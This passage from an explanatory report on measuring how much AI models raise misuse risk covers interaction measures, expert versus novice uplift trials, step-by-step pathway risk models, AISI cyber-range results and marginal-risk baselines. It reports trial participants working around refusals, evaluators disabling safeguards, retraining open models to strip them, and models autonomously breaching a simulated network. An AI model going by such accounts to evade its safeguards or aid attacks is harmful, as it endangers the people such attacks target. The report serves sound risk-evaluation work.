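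In a qualitative or crossover interaction, an exposure helps one group and hurts another. The choice of scale then matters little, because subtraction and division both show the effects going in opposite directions. In a breast cancer trial, women under 50 with low levels of a hormone receptor did better without the drug tamoxifen, and everyone else did better with it. An AI model would produce a comparable result if its mistakes misled beginners, while experts noticed the mistakes and benefited from the rest of its output.

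### When do the data show that some people need both causes?

Interaction measures describe groups, but they sometimes establish something about individuals. Suppose that nobody needed both exposures to get the disease. Everyone who got it with both would then also have got it with at least one of them alone, so R11 could not be larger than R10 and R01 put together. It follows that some people need both whenever:

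R11 − R10 − R01 > 0

In Pearce and Greenland's table this comes to 35 − 10 − 5 = 20. At least 20 people in every 1,000 would get cancer if they had both exposures but not if they had only one.

The test becomes easier to pass under monotonicity, the assumption that neither exposure ever prevents the disease. Anyone who would fall ill with neither exposure would then also fall ill with either one, so adding R10 to R01 counts those people twice. Correcting for the double count gives a weaker condition:

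R11 − R10 − R01 + R00 > 0

This is ordinary positive additive interaction, and the minimum rises to 21 people per 1,000. Some people need both causes if the RERI is above 0 with monotonicity, or above 1 without it. Even above 1, some people could in principle fall ill with both exposures or with neither, but not with just one. VanderWeele and Knol report that a RERI above 2 shows that some people fall ill only with both, even without assuming monotonicity. Their example is a study of diarrhoea in people infected with rotavirus, the parasite *Giardia* or both, where the RERI was 7.96 (95% confidence interval 3.13 to 18.92).

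All these tests assume that nothing else explains the differences between the four groups. They also work in only one direction, since a group can fail them and still contain people who need both causes. Pearce and Greenland show this with a cohort of two people:

| | Neither cause | Cause A only | Cause B only | Both causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1, for whom either cause is enough | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
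| Person 2, who needs both | No | No | No | Yes |
| Share with the outcome | 0% | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Each cause alone raises the share by 50 percentage points and the two together raise it by 100, so the effects are exactly additive. An analyst who saw only the bottom row could not tell whether anyone needed both causes, because the same row would result if one person responded only to cause A and the other only to cause B.

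Now let cause A be access to a model and cause B be prior training. Person 1 can learn the missing information from either one, while person 2 can use the model's answers only after training. The model therefore helps person 1 only without training and person 2 only with it. On average, it adds 50 percentage points with or without training, so an evaluator could easily but wrongly report that training makes no difference to the model's effect. Pearce and Greenland explain that the joint effect is more than additive when people like person 2 outnumber people like person 1, and less than additive when the reverse is true.

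Even a clear interaction between two causes reveals little about how they work. VanderWeele and Knol repeat an example in which a disease requires two independent stages, each with a 1% chance. One exposure doubles the chance of the first stage, and another raises that of the second to 5%. The risk is 0.01% with neither exposure, 0.02% or 0.05% with one, and 0.10% with both. The joint effect is more than additive, although neither exposure changes what the other does. The same pattern would appear if a model helped with one stage of a task and the user's skill helped with another.

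Researchers also usually can't count the people who need both causes. Lee (2017), in *Sharp bounds on sufficient-cause interactions under the assumption of no redundancy*, explains that two causes allow nine classes of sufficient cause without assuming monotonicity, while the data provide only four risks. Researchers can only test for classes that involve both causes and set limits on how common they are. In a study of high blood pressure, Lee calculates that between 4.1% and 27.2% of people would complete a sufficient cause that included both being overweight and being 40 or older. Once Lee allows for chance, the lower limit falls to zero.

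### Skill and access to a model

An evaluator who wants to know how skill changes a model's effect needs the same four figures: results for skilled and unskilled people, each with and without the model. Suppose an invented trial measured success at one unnamed task:

| | Without the model | With the model | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 1% | 4% | 3 points | 4 |
| Experts | 20% | 40% | 20 points | 2 |

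In this trial, the model quadruples novices' success rate and only doubles experts', but it produces nearly seven times as many extra successes per expert as per novice. Which group it helps more depends on whether we compare the ratio of success rates with and without the model or the difference between them, so people who disagree about this may be looking at the same results.

The four figures still don't show what would happen if someone trained the novices, because researchers can randomly assign access to a model but not a doctorate. VanderWeele and Knol give the example of a housing programme that reduces hospital stays more among homeless people who have part-time jobs. If employment is only a sign of better mental health, finding jobs for the others would not make the programme work better for them. Experts may likewise gain more from a model because of patience, money or helpful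 colleagues. An evaluator can use a trial that randomises only the model to identify who gains most without knowing why. Claiming that a person needed both the skill and the model requires stronger evidence that the skill itself made the difference.

### Tests that included experts and less experienced people

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) is an early study with all four groups. The participants were 50 experts with doctorates and laboratory experience and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. The researchers randomly gave half of each cohort the internet alone and the other half the internet and GPT-4, a model from 2023. Everyone completed five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and expert graders who did not know which answers had involved the model scored them out of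 10.

| Average gain with GPT-4, in points out of 10 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.41 |

None of these gains was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons, though the gain in total accuracy would have been if it were the only one tested. The experts' gain in accuracy was more than three times the students', which looks like a sign that expertise makes a model more useful.

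However, the two cohorts used different versions of the model. The experts had a research version that answered dangerous questions directly, while the students had the standard version with its safeguards. Some students spent a lot of time trying to get around the refusals. A simple text search found refusals or technical errors in about 10% of the students' conversations and 1% of the experts'. The difference between the cohorts therefore combines the effects of expertise and of removing safeguards. The students were also older and better educated than OpenAI had intended, and about half of them used language models every day, which very few of the experts did. OpenAI declined to draw strong conclusions from comparing the two cohorts. The study is now mainly of historical interest because of its design and because GPT-4 is old.

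Newer evidence is mixed. In April 2026, Anthropic published a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. More than a dozen biology and biosecurity experts had tried to get dangerous help from the model, and several independently concluded that it "helps most where the user knows least". One expert warned that they might have this impression partly because people have trouble spotting errors outside their own field.

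The same system card also calls the model a "force-multiplier of existing capabilities". Biologists with doctorates but no background in weapons or defence used the model to write plans, and all of their plans had critical shortcomings, but the specialists who used it consistently produced largely feasible plans. Anthropic assumed that the specialists could have written feasible plans without the model, so it relied mainly on their ratings of how much the model had helped. The median rating was 2 out of 4, which meant that the model saved an expert meaningful time.

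In June 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 reported that the model's help in chemistry was greater for people with more expertise. Specialists rated its help as close to that of another specialist, while people with doctorates in other areas rated it as moderate. These ratings are weak evidence of a difference because they came from separate exercises, and the two groups may have understood "moderate" differently.

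A benign exercise from the same system card suggests the opposite. Six teams, each made up of a biologist and someone skilled in using language models, designed ways to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Three of the biologists were specialists in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on scientific quality and feasibility, and Anthropic suggests that the model had "nullified the difference in specialist knowledge". With so few teams, chance could plausibly explain the result. If all six had been equally good, at least two generalist teams would have beaten every specialist team about one time in five. Anthropic also describes no teams that worked without the model, so it is unclear how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it.

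The comparison by Zhang and colleagues, in which novices with models beat experts on three sets of biology questions, is also incomplete, because those experts had only the internet. The studies that bear most directly on skill fill in the four groups as follows:

| Study | Less skilled, no model | Less skilled, with model | More skilled, no model | More skilled, with model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
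| OpenAI, 2024 | Yes | Yes, with safeguards | Yes | Yes, without refusals |
| Zhang and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hong and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Anthropic, plant exercise | No | Yes | No | Yes |

None of these studies can show how a user's skill changes a model's effect, because each either lacks a group needed for the comparison or gave its groups different models. According to METR, trials with experts are hard to run because experts are harder to recruit than novices, success in new research is harder to define than success at an established procedure, and work with dangerous potential needs closer supervision.

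### Why a gain in score is not a gain in risk

Even a perfect version of OpenAI's study would have measured an interaction in scores, and a one-point difference in score doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of harm. In OpenAI's scheme, a participant who missed an early step got no accuracy points for the more advanced steps, and in principle only a full 10 meant that the answer would work. The researchers used 8 as a level of concern but acknowledged that it was difficult to turn scores into a risk threshold.

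A model can raise novices' scores more than experts' but raise experts' chance of success more. Suppose, as an invented example, that it raises novices' scores from 3 to 5 and experts' scores from 7 to 8. Suppose also that the chance of completing the task is zero at a score of 3, 1% at 5, 20% at 7 and 40% at 8. Novices gain twice as many points as experts, but their chance of success rises by 1 percentage point while experts' rises by 20. To show that a model's effect on the risk of harm depends on the user's expertise, a study would have to measure that risk for novices and experts, each with and without the model, and no study has done so.

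### Should evaluators worry more about experts or novices?

Some people who work on biosecurity think the laboratory trials had the wrong priority in testing only novices. They argue that experts will benefit from a new model first, because experts know what to ask and can recognise a bad answer. By the time a beginner can complete a difficult procedure with a model's help, people with relevant training may have been using similar help for years, so a developer that waited for a trial to show novices succeeding would be warned late.

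They also cite past attacks involving trained scientists. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which attacked the Tokyo subway with nerve gas in 1995, had members with graduate degrees in science. US investigators concluded that a senior biodefence researcher carried out the anthrax attacks of 2001. In component-cause terms, a trained person is more likely to have the other necessary causes already, so a model's help is more likely to supply the last one missing. An observation by OpenAI researchers in 2024 supports this. They found dangerous information surprisingly easy to get online, and inferred from the rarity of biological attacks that people were more likely to be stopped by a lack of laboratory access and expertise.

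Novices vastly outnumber experts. If the wish to kill large numbers of people is equally rare in both groups, almost everyone who has it will be a novice, so a very small effect on each of them could outweigh a large effect on the few experts who do.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 1,000 novices with harmful intentions for every such expert. A model raises the expert's chance of success from 5% to 10%, which adds 0.05 expected harms. If it also raises each novice's chance from zero to 1 in 10,000, the novices add 0.1 expected harms, twice as many as the expert. If it raises each novice's chance to only 1 in 100,000, they add 0.01, a fifth as many as the expert. The disagreement therefore depends on how much the model raises each novice's chance and how many novices there are for each expert. It also depends on whether the two groups are equally likely to want to cause harm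 and whether an expert's attack would be worse.

Trials are unlikely to measure that tiny change. With a gain of 1 in 10,000, researchers would have to give the model to about 10,000 people to expect one extra success, and the largest public laboratory trial had 153 participants. A trial that finds no benefit for novices therefore can't rule out an effect large enough for the argument about numbers to succeed. It can't support that argument either, so the argument depends on a guess about the size of the effect. The case for testing experts first is stronger when it is based on early warning, since a large trial could at least detect a change from 5% to 10%.

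"Expert" and "novice" are also crude categories here. A model matters most to people who lack only what it can supply, such as trained biologists unfamiliar with one specialised field. Anthropic's trials with biologists from outside weapons and defence work come close to testing such people, but they assess only written plans.

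## How does help at one step change the risk of the whole pathway?

An uplift study can show that a model makes people better at one task, but the harm requires every step of the pathway to succeed. Risk modellers estimate the risk of the harm by giving each step a probability and combining the probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the technique to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors. The study's engineers drew fault trees, which start from an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. Engineers call a combination with no unnecessary failures a minimal cut set. This is very close to Rothman's sufficient cause, though the comparison is an interpretation.

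### Multiplying the steps

If every step is necessary, the chance of completing a pathway of three steps is:

P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2)

Each probability after the first is conditional on passing the earlier steps, and the attempts that pass can differ a lot from the average. Suppose half of a group succeeds at any step 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. The average success rate is 50% at each step, and multiplying the averages gives a 25% chance of completing two steps. But four fifths of the people who pass the first step come from the abler half, so 68% of them pass the second, and the true figure is 34%. Over four steps, the true figure is about 21%, while multiplying the averages gives 6%.

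The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues shows the same effect in real people. In the group of 76 without models, about 55%, 18% and 12% succeeded at the three core tasks, based on the published differences and ratios. Multiplying these rates predicts that about one person would complete all three, but five did. For the group with models, the same calculation predicts one or two people, but four did. Participants who succeeded at one task were evidently more likely to succeed at the others.

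Multiplying the success rates of separate steps can understate or overstate the risk of the whole pathway. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives the extreme case of understatement, in which one hidden factor decides whether every attempt in a campaign succeeds. If that factor is favourable with probability r, the chance of completing two steps is r, not r². With r at 10%, multiplying would give 1%, understating the risk tenfold. Multiplying would overstate the risk if an early step used up an attacker's money or alerted defenders, making the later steps harder.

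In the planning study by Gupta and colleagues, the graders judged each step as though the earlier ones had succeeded, as the product rule requires. Laboratory trials meet this requirement less closely because they give everyone a fresh start on each task, with good materials, whether or not the person could have got that far alone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues study a similar practice in tests of AI agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision), where evaluators start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone. To apply the results to real use, an evaluator has to assume that the agent's chance of success at a milestone is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before, and the test itself can't show whether this is true.

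### Other routes and repeated attempts

An attacker may have more than one way to complete a step. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* separates cases where the attacker can try every way from cases where they can try only one. If they can try two independent ways, A and B, the chance that at least one works is:

P(A) + P(B) − P(A) × P(B)

The subtraction avoids double-counting attempts in which both ways would work. In another invented example, an attacker can try two ways that each work 20% of the time, and succeeds 36% of the time overall. If a model doubles the success rate of one way to 40%, the total rises to 52%, less than one and a half times as high. An attacker who could try only one way would choose the improved one and double their chance from 20% to 40%. The same help therefore matters less to someone who already has a good alternative.

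The formula can mislead if two routes share a step. Suppose both routes need the same material, which the attacker has a 10% chance of getting, and that everything else on each route works 90% of the time. Each route then has a 9% chance of success. Treating them as independent gives about a 17% chance that at least one succeeds, but the true figure is 9.9%, because both fail whenever the attacker can't get the material. A model that made the second route possible would add less than one percentage point.

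Attackers can also try again, and the risk then depends on how much progress they lose when they fail. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues compare agents that start over after every failure with agents that keep their progress. In a task with two milestones, an agent might have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing each milestone per attempt, and be able to make 100 attempts. Their formulas give a risk of about 1 in 10,000 if the agent starts over each time, and about 1 in 200 if it keeps its progress.

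A record of failures is harder to interpret when an agent can keep its progress after failing. In one example, an agent fails all ten tests at each of four milestones. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, this record supports the claim, at 97.5% confidence, that the risk of it completing the task within 169 attempts is at most 1%. If the agent keeps its progress, the same record supports that claim for only 10 attempts.

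### An example with four steps

The following example uses invented conditional probabilities for a pathway with four necessary steps. A model doubles the chance of success at step 2 and raises the chance at step 3 by half.

| Where the model helps | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Whole pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Step 2 only | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.008 |
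| Step 3 only | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.006 |
| Both steps | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.012 |

The model triples the risk, from 4 in 1,000 to 12 in 1,000. If the developer removed only the help with step 2, the risk would fall by half, to 6 in 1,000. Removing only the help with step 3 would cut it by a third, to 8 in 1,000, and removing both would cut it by two thirds, back to 4 in 1,000. The two separate reductions add up to five sixths, more than the two thirds from removing both, because some of the risk is counted in each, as it was for smoking and drinking.

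Helping with both steps also raises the risk by more than the sum of the separate increases. Help with step 2 alone adds 4 in 1,000 and help with step 3 alone adds 2 in 1,000, but help with both adds 8 in 1,000. An evaluator who tested the two kinds of help separately and added the results would miss a quarter of the increase.

If step 4 has no chance of success, neither does the whole pathway, however much the model improves the other steps. If step 4 has a 0.1 probability of success, even a model that made the first three steps certain could raise the total only to 0.1. An evaluator who can show that a necessary step is currently impossible, and that the model doesn't help with it, has a strong argument that the model adds no risk for now. That argument would fail as soon as some other development raised step 4's probability above zero.

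Small gains can combine into a large one if a model helps at every step. In a pathway of ten steps, raising each step's chance of success from 60% to 95% would raise the chance of completing all ten from about 0.6% to about 60%. That is about a hundredfold increase, although no single step's chance doubles. Separate trials of the steps could miss this increase completely if each trial is too small to detect a moderate gain.

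### SaferAI's models of cyber risk

The most detailed public attempt to put numbers on such pathways is *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, published in December 2025 by the organisation SaferAI with researchers from several other institutions. It covers nine scenarios, from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to espionage by the most capable states. For each scenario, the researchers estimate the expected damage per year, in dollars, by multiplying four factors:

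- the number of attackers
- the number of attempts each makes per year
- the probability that an attempt succeeds
- the damage from each success

One method divides an attack into necessary steps, using a standard catalogue of attackers' objectives. It estimates the chance of success at each step given success at the previous one, then multiplies these probabilities. Considering just the previous step is a shortcut, and it is exact only if nobody can pass that step without having passed all the earlier ones.

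The researchers first estimated each factor for attackers with no useful AI, mostly from historical data. They then estimated how the factors would change if attackers had full access to an AI system that could solve particular benchmark problems. They considered two levels of AI ability, the state of the art in October 2025 and that of a hypothetical system able to solve even the hardest problems they had selected from two benchmarks.

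The second set of estimates needed experts, so the researchers approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom agreed to take part. They worked on a single scenario, ransomware attacks on small businesses, in which criminals lock a victim's data and demand payment. They gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and revised them. With ten factors and five benchmark problems for each, one scenario could require 50 estimates per person in each round. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers simulated experts by instructing copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different specialists. One human expert checked the results for implausible values.

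At the October 2025 level of AI ability, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios and below it in two, espionage by top states and ransomware attacks on large businesses. The simulated experts attributed the lower risk to AI tools sometimes misleading skilled attackers or slowing them down. But the SaferAI researchers found that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall may come from the method. None of the four factors stood out as the main source of increased risk across the scenarios.

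Both human and simulated experts worked on the ransomware scenario for small businesses. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compound because the formula multiplies the quantities together. If all three were 70% lower, the product would be about 1/37 as large. In the actual comparison, the human experts' estimates of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated ones.

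Nobody knows which group was closer to the truth. One human expert's estimate for attackers with AI was a third of their estimate for attackers without it, apparently because they overlooked the baseline. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark problem, however difficult. The researchers call their results illustrative and "do not recommend making use of the exact numbers for decision-making". They think the models can still help with relative judgements, such as which defences to strengthen first. Even this limited use seems optimistic for the eight scenarios that no panel of human experts estimated.

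### Dividing the increase among the steps

The SaferAI researchers also used Shapley values to calculate how much of the change in risk came from each factor. Shapley values follow the same averaging rule as average attributable fractions. In the four-step example, improving step 2 adds 0.004 of the total 0.008 increase if it is done first and 0.006 if it is done last. The average is 0.005, so this method attributes 62.5% of the increase to step 2 and 37.5% to step 3.

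However, the researchers apply the method to the logarithm of the risk. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so a factor contributes the same amount in every order and there is nothing left to average. Its share is the logarithm of its own gain divided by the logarithm of the total gain. The model doubles step 2, multiplies step 3 by 1.5 and triples the total, so the shares are:

- Step 2: log 2 / log 3 = 63%
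- Step 3: log 1.5 / log 3 = 37%

These shares happen to be almost the same as those calculated without logarithms, but the two methods can give different results. If one step improved tenfold and another twofold, the first step's share would be 77% on the log scale and 71% on the ordinary scale. Neither scale is uniquely correct, but the log scale suits a model that multiplies its factors.

When some factors fall while others rise, the researchers divide each factor's logarithmic change by the sum of the absolute values of all the changes. If one factor triples and another halves, the shares are 61% and −39%, which add up to 100% only if the minus sign is ignored.

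These percentages divide the increase in risk among the steps where the model helped, not responsibility between the model and its user. In the example, steps 1 and 4 get 0% because the model didn't change them, although the harm is impossible without them. Someone who read "63% and 37%" as a complete account of the causes would conclude that the user contributed nothing, even if the user intended the harm and completed those two steps alone.

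The log scale also fails when a model makes something possible that was impossible before, because the earlier probability was zero and zero has no logarithm. The SaferAI researchers describe a related difficulty with attacks that nobody currently attempts. Since the baseline number of attackers is zero, the researchers would have to estimate the new number directly instead of scaling up the baseline. This problem is especially likely with extreme harms.

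### Do benchmark scores stand for steps?

No data connect a benchmark score to an attacker's chance of success, so SaferAI's estimates depend entirely on the experts' judgement of that link. The researchers used two benchmarks, one of contest-style security puzzles and the other of real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, yet the scenario with the largest increase at the October 2025 level was fraudulent email, which depends mainly on deception. The simulated experts had to guess how well a system would write a convincing message from how well it solved security problems.

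They also sometimes gave a *lower* risk for a system that could solve a harder problem, although their instructions said it could also solve all the easier ones. The human experts did not do this, but they had seen all the problems together, which may have prompted them to make their estimates rise with each harder problem.

Testing the whole sequence avoids some of this guesswork. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to attack from start to finish. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network in 3 of 10 attempts, averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps, which would earn half the available marks if each step were scored equally, but it never completed the attack.

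Results also go out of date quickly. AISI later found that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second range that no model had solved before. SaferAI's October 2025 figures describe systems that are now far behind, so its hypothetical higher level is probably a better guide to current models. Evaluators can update the method's estimate by entering a new benchmark score, but this stops working once models solve the benchmark's hardest problems, because every later model then gets the same estimate.

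The estimates also assume that attackers can get past every safeguard and that defences don't improve. The first assumption tends to raise the estimated effect of a released model, and so does the second if defenders adapt. Jackson and colleagues, some of whom work at SaferAI, write that there is no consensus on the state of the art in AI risk modelling. They also point out that nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor might fail, but nobody can do this for a general-purpose AI system.

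### When the model does nearly all the technical work

So far, the model has helped with some steps and people have done the rest. A result from December 2026 comes close to a model doing every step. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026) describes a test on AISI's hardest cyber range to date, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

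Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack on a similar network would be. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the intrusion. One security feature was off for technical reasons, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services. But AISI thinks that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human guiding the model could improve the results.

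Under the product rule, the technical steps in this test act almost as a single step with a probability close to 1, although 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 100%. If a model made steps 2 and 3 of the four-step example certain, the total probability would be 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 0.1, or 0.05, and more help with those steps could not raise it. The remaining risk would depend on steps 1 and 4. In a real attack, the corresponding conditions include a person who wants to do harm, access to the model without its safeguards, and defenders who fail to stop the attack in time.

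Even here, the model's attributable fraction depends on whether the attacker could have succeeded without it, not on how much of the work it did. AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which can't be learned from a simulated attack by a model alone. Someone with no technical skill presumably has close to no chance of succeeding without a model, so almost all of their successes would be attributable to it. An elite team might have broken in anyway, so a smaller share of its successes might be attributable to the model.

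The models also cannot do every kind of technical work yet. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 39% of the challenges rated "Hard" on real software and hardware, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any rated "Elite". The two models' results are much closer on these separate challenges than on AISI's range, where one always succeeded and the other never did. A long chain of necessary steps would produce the larger gap on the range, but the tests differ in too many other ways to be sure that this is the reason.

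The range result also concerns only one of SaferAI's four factors, the probability of success. A cheap and reliable attack could attract more attackers and let each of them try more often. If the model doubled the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the probability of success, expected damage would rise eightfold, but a test of success rates would show only the doubled probability.

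## What should a model's contribution be compared with?

Even when a model does nearly all the technical work, its measured effect depends on what its users would have had instead. An evaluator could compare it with no help at all, a search engine, older models or a rival's model of about the same strength. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 11% of the people who attempt some unnamed task succeed with a new model:

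| What people have without the new model | Success rate without it | Difference | Ratio | Attributable fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 1% | 10 points | 11 | 91% |
| The internet | 5% | 6 points | 2.2 | 55% |
| The internet and older models | 8% | 3 points | 1.4 | 27% |
| All of these and a rival's new model | 10% | 1 point | 1.1 | 9% |

The developer could truthfully report that its model makes success eleven times as likely, or that it raises the success rate by only ten percentage points.

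*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists other possible baselines, including human performance and the developer's own previous model. It defines marginal risk as the difference in risk relative to a chosen baseline, and absolute risk as the total. By that definition, every row of the table gives a marginal effect. Much of the argument about marginal risk is therefore about which row to use.

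### The case for counting only added risk

The argument became prominent in the debate over open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters ("weights") so that other people can run and modify the model themselves. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), a policy brief had already urged people to think about the marginal risk of such models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this advice into six steps. An analyst should:

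1. identify the threat and the likely attackers
2. describe the risk that exists without open models
3. describe the existing defences
4. give evidence that open models add to the risk
5. consider how easily defenders could respond
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found that only one covered them all. The other six may have been right, but they couldn't show by themselves that open models had made society less safe. One problem was that accurate information a model gave about dangerous pathogens might already be on the internet.

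They also applied the steps to two threats. For automated searches for software flaws, they judged the marginal risk low, partly because attackers had long had tools for this and defenders could use AI too. For fake sexual images of real people, they judged it considerable, because users with little skill could adapt open models to depict a particular person. The first judgement dates from February 2024 and is a poor guide to today's models.

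In its strongest form, the marginal-risk position is that only harm beyond what existing technology allows should count against a release. The best argument for it is that withholding a model can't prevent harms that would happen anyway. In the last row of the table, withholding the new model prevents one success per 100 attempts, and the other ten still occur. Everyone with a legitimate use for the model also loses it. A regulator who counted all 11 successes against the model would also have to count 5 against the internet.

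There is also a practical reason to use a comparison, which Williams and colleagues say is usually easier to make than an estimate of the total risk, because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin. They call marginal risk a sensible approach in general. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) also argues that an open model adds minimal risk if it only replicates capabilities that are cheap and accessible elsewhere. It adds that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against such baselines, which it considers a failing.

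However, Kapoor and colleagues did not offer their six steps as a complete rule for deciding what to release. They write that the steps don't weigh risks against benefits, cover risks nobody has thought of, or get companies to coordinate. The comparison can also go out of date after release. Users can retrain an open model to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take back copies people have downloaded.

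Similarly, a principle in European transport regulation requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. But a new train often replaces an old one, while a new AI model is usually used alongside existing models, so it can add to the total danger even if it is just as safe as they are.

### Ten small steps

Suppose people with only the internet succeed 5% of the time, and each release in a series of models raises that rate by 10% of its previous value. The rate is 5.5% after the first release, 6.05% after the second, and about 13% after the tenth, which is 2.6 times the original rate. Someone who compared each release only with the one before would see a 10% increase each time.

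A trial would probably also miss each increase. Even the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Ten such trials, each comparing a new model with its predecessor, could easily all produce "no significant difference" while the success rate more than doubled overall.

*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI from baselines that include the most dangerous models already available, and finds that developers don't consistently specify which kind they use. When models are compared with the second kind, each can look safe while the combined risk gradually becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep" in its report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*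 (2026) gives the same warning and contrasts developers' practice with traditional risk management, which considers how severe and how likely a harm is.

*marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a developer can shrink the marginal risk of each release by making smaller improvements more often, without slowing its overall progress. In the invented series, twenty releases that each raised success by about 4.9% would have the same total effect as ten that each raised it by 10%. Small increases also add up across developers, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by about 10%.

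Each comparison is still correct, because each release in the series added only a tenth. The mistake is to treat ten correct answers about single releases as an answer about the series. A limit on the total would prevent this. For example, a rule against more than doubling the original 5% would have stopped the eighth release, even though it added the same proportion as the first.

### OpenAI's fixed date

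One way to stop the baseline rising is to fix it at a date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out when the company will add safeguards to its models. One of its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons compares a model's contribution with unlimited access to the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT appeared. For help with AI research, OpenAI instead uses what its own researchers could do in 2024 as the baseline.

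The main advantage of a fixed date is that earlier releases can't make a later one look harmless. In the series of ten, the tenth model would count as multiplying success by 2.6 rather than 1.1. Evaluators can also compare models released years apart, because the reference point stays the same.

The main disadvantage is that things other than AI have also changed since 2021. Suppose that better tutorials and cheaper equipment have raised the success rate without AI from 3% in 2021 to the 5% in the first table. Measured against 2021, the new model adds 8 percentage points, but 2 of those points come from the tutorials and equipment. The Frontier Model Forum points out that threats change over time, sometimes for reasons unrelated to AI. It also warns that a developer might be unable to keep to a fixed standard if its competitors don't.

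A trial also can't recreate the conditions of 2021, because researchers can tell a control group not to use language models but can't remove everything that people have published or learned since then. Control groups in the published trials used the internet as it was when the trials took place. If that was more useful than the internet of 2021, the trials understate the gain that OpenAI's threshold refers to.

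A fixed date also becomes less informative as models improve. Once every leading model far exceeds the 2021 baseline, the comparison no longer helps anyone choose between them. It still gives developers a reason to keep their safeguards, which may be its more important use.

OpenAI combines its fixed baseline with a moving one. The fixed date helps determine whether a model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, and competitors' behaviour can affect how strong those safeguards must be. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

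OpenAI may not keep the 2021 reference point. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets legal requirements in California and the European Union, retains it but defines the lowest level of weapons risk by comparison with public information or search engines, with no date. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework*.

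### When any of several models would have served

Suppose an attacker lacks one piece of information that any of three models could supply, and gets it from the second. Without the second model, the attacker would have used the first or third. Removing any single model would not have prevented the harm, so each model's attributable fraction is 0%, even though removing all three would have prevented it. The harm is an etiologic case for the second model but not an excess case. With smoking and drinking, by contrast, the separate fractions added up to more than 100%.

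Epidemiologists call people who get the outcome from either of two exposures alone the "competitive-action" type. Pearce and Greenland explain that this counts as a form of antagonism because whichever exposure acts first prevents the other from having an effect. If everyone in a group is this type, the risk is 0% with neither exposure and 100% with one or both. The additive interaction is 100 − 100 − 100 + 0, or −100 percentage points. Someone who studied the second exposure only in people who already had the first would conclude that it was harmless.

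Real models may be less interchangeable than this. Williams and colleagues give three conditions that must hold if a company is to weaken its safeguards to a competitor's level without increasing misuse:

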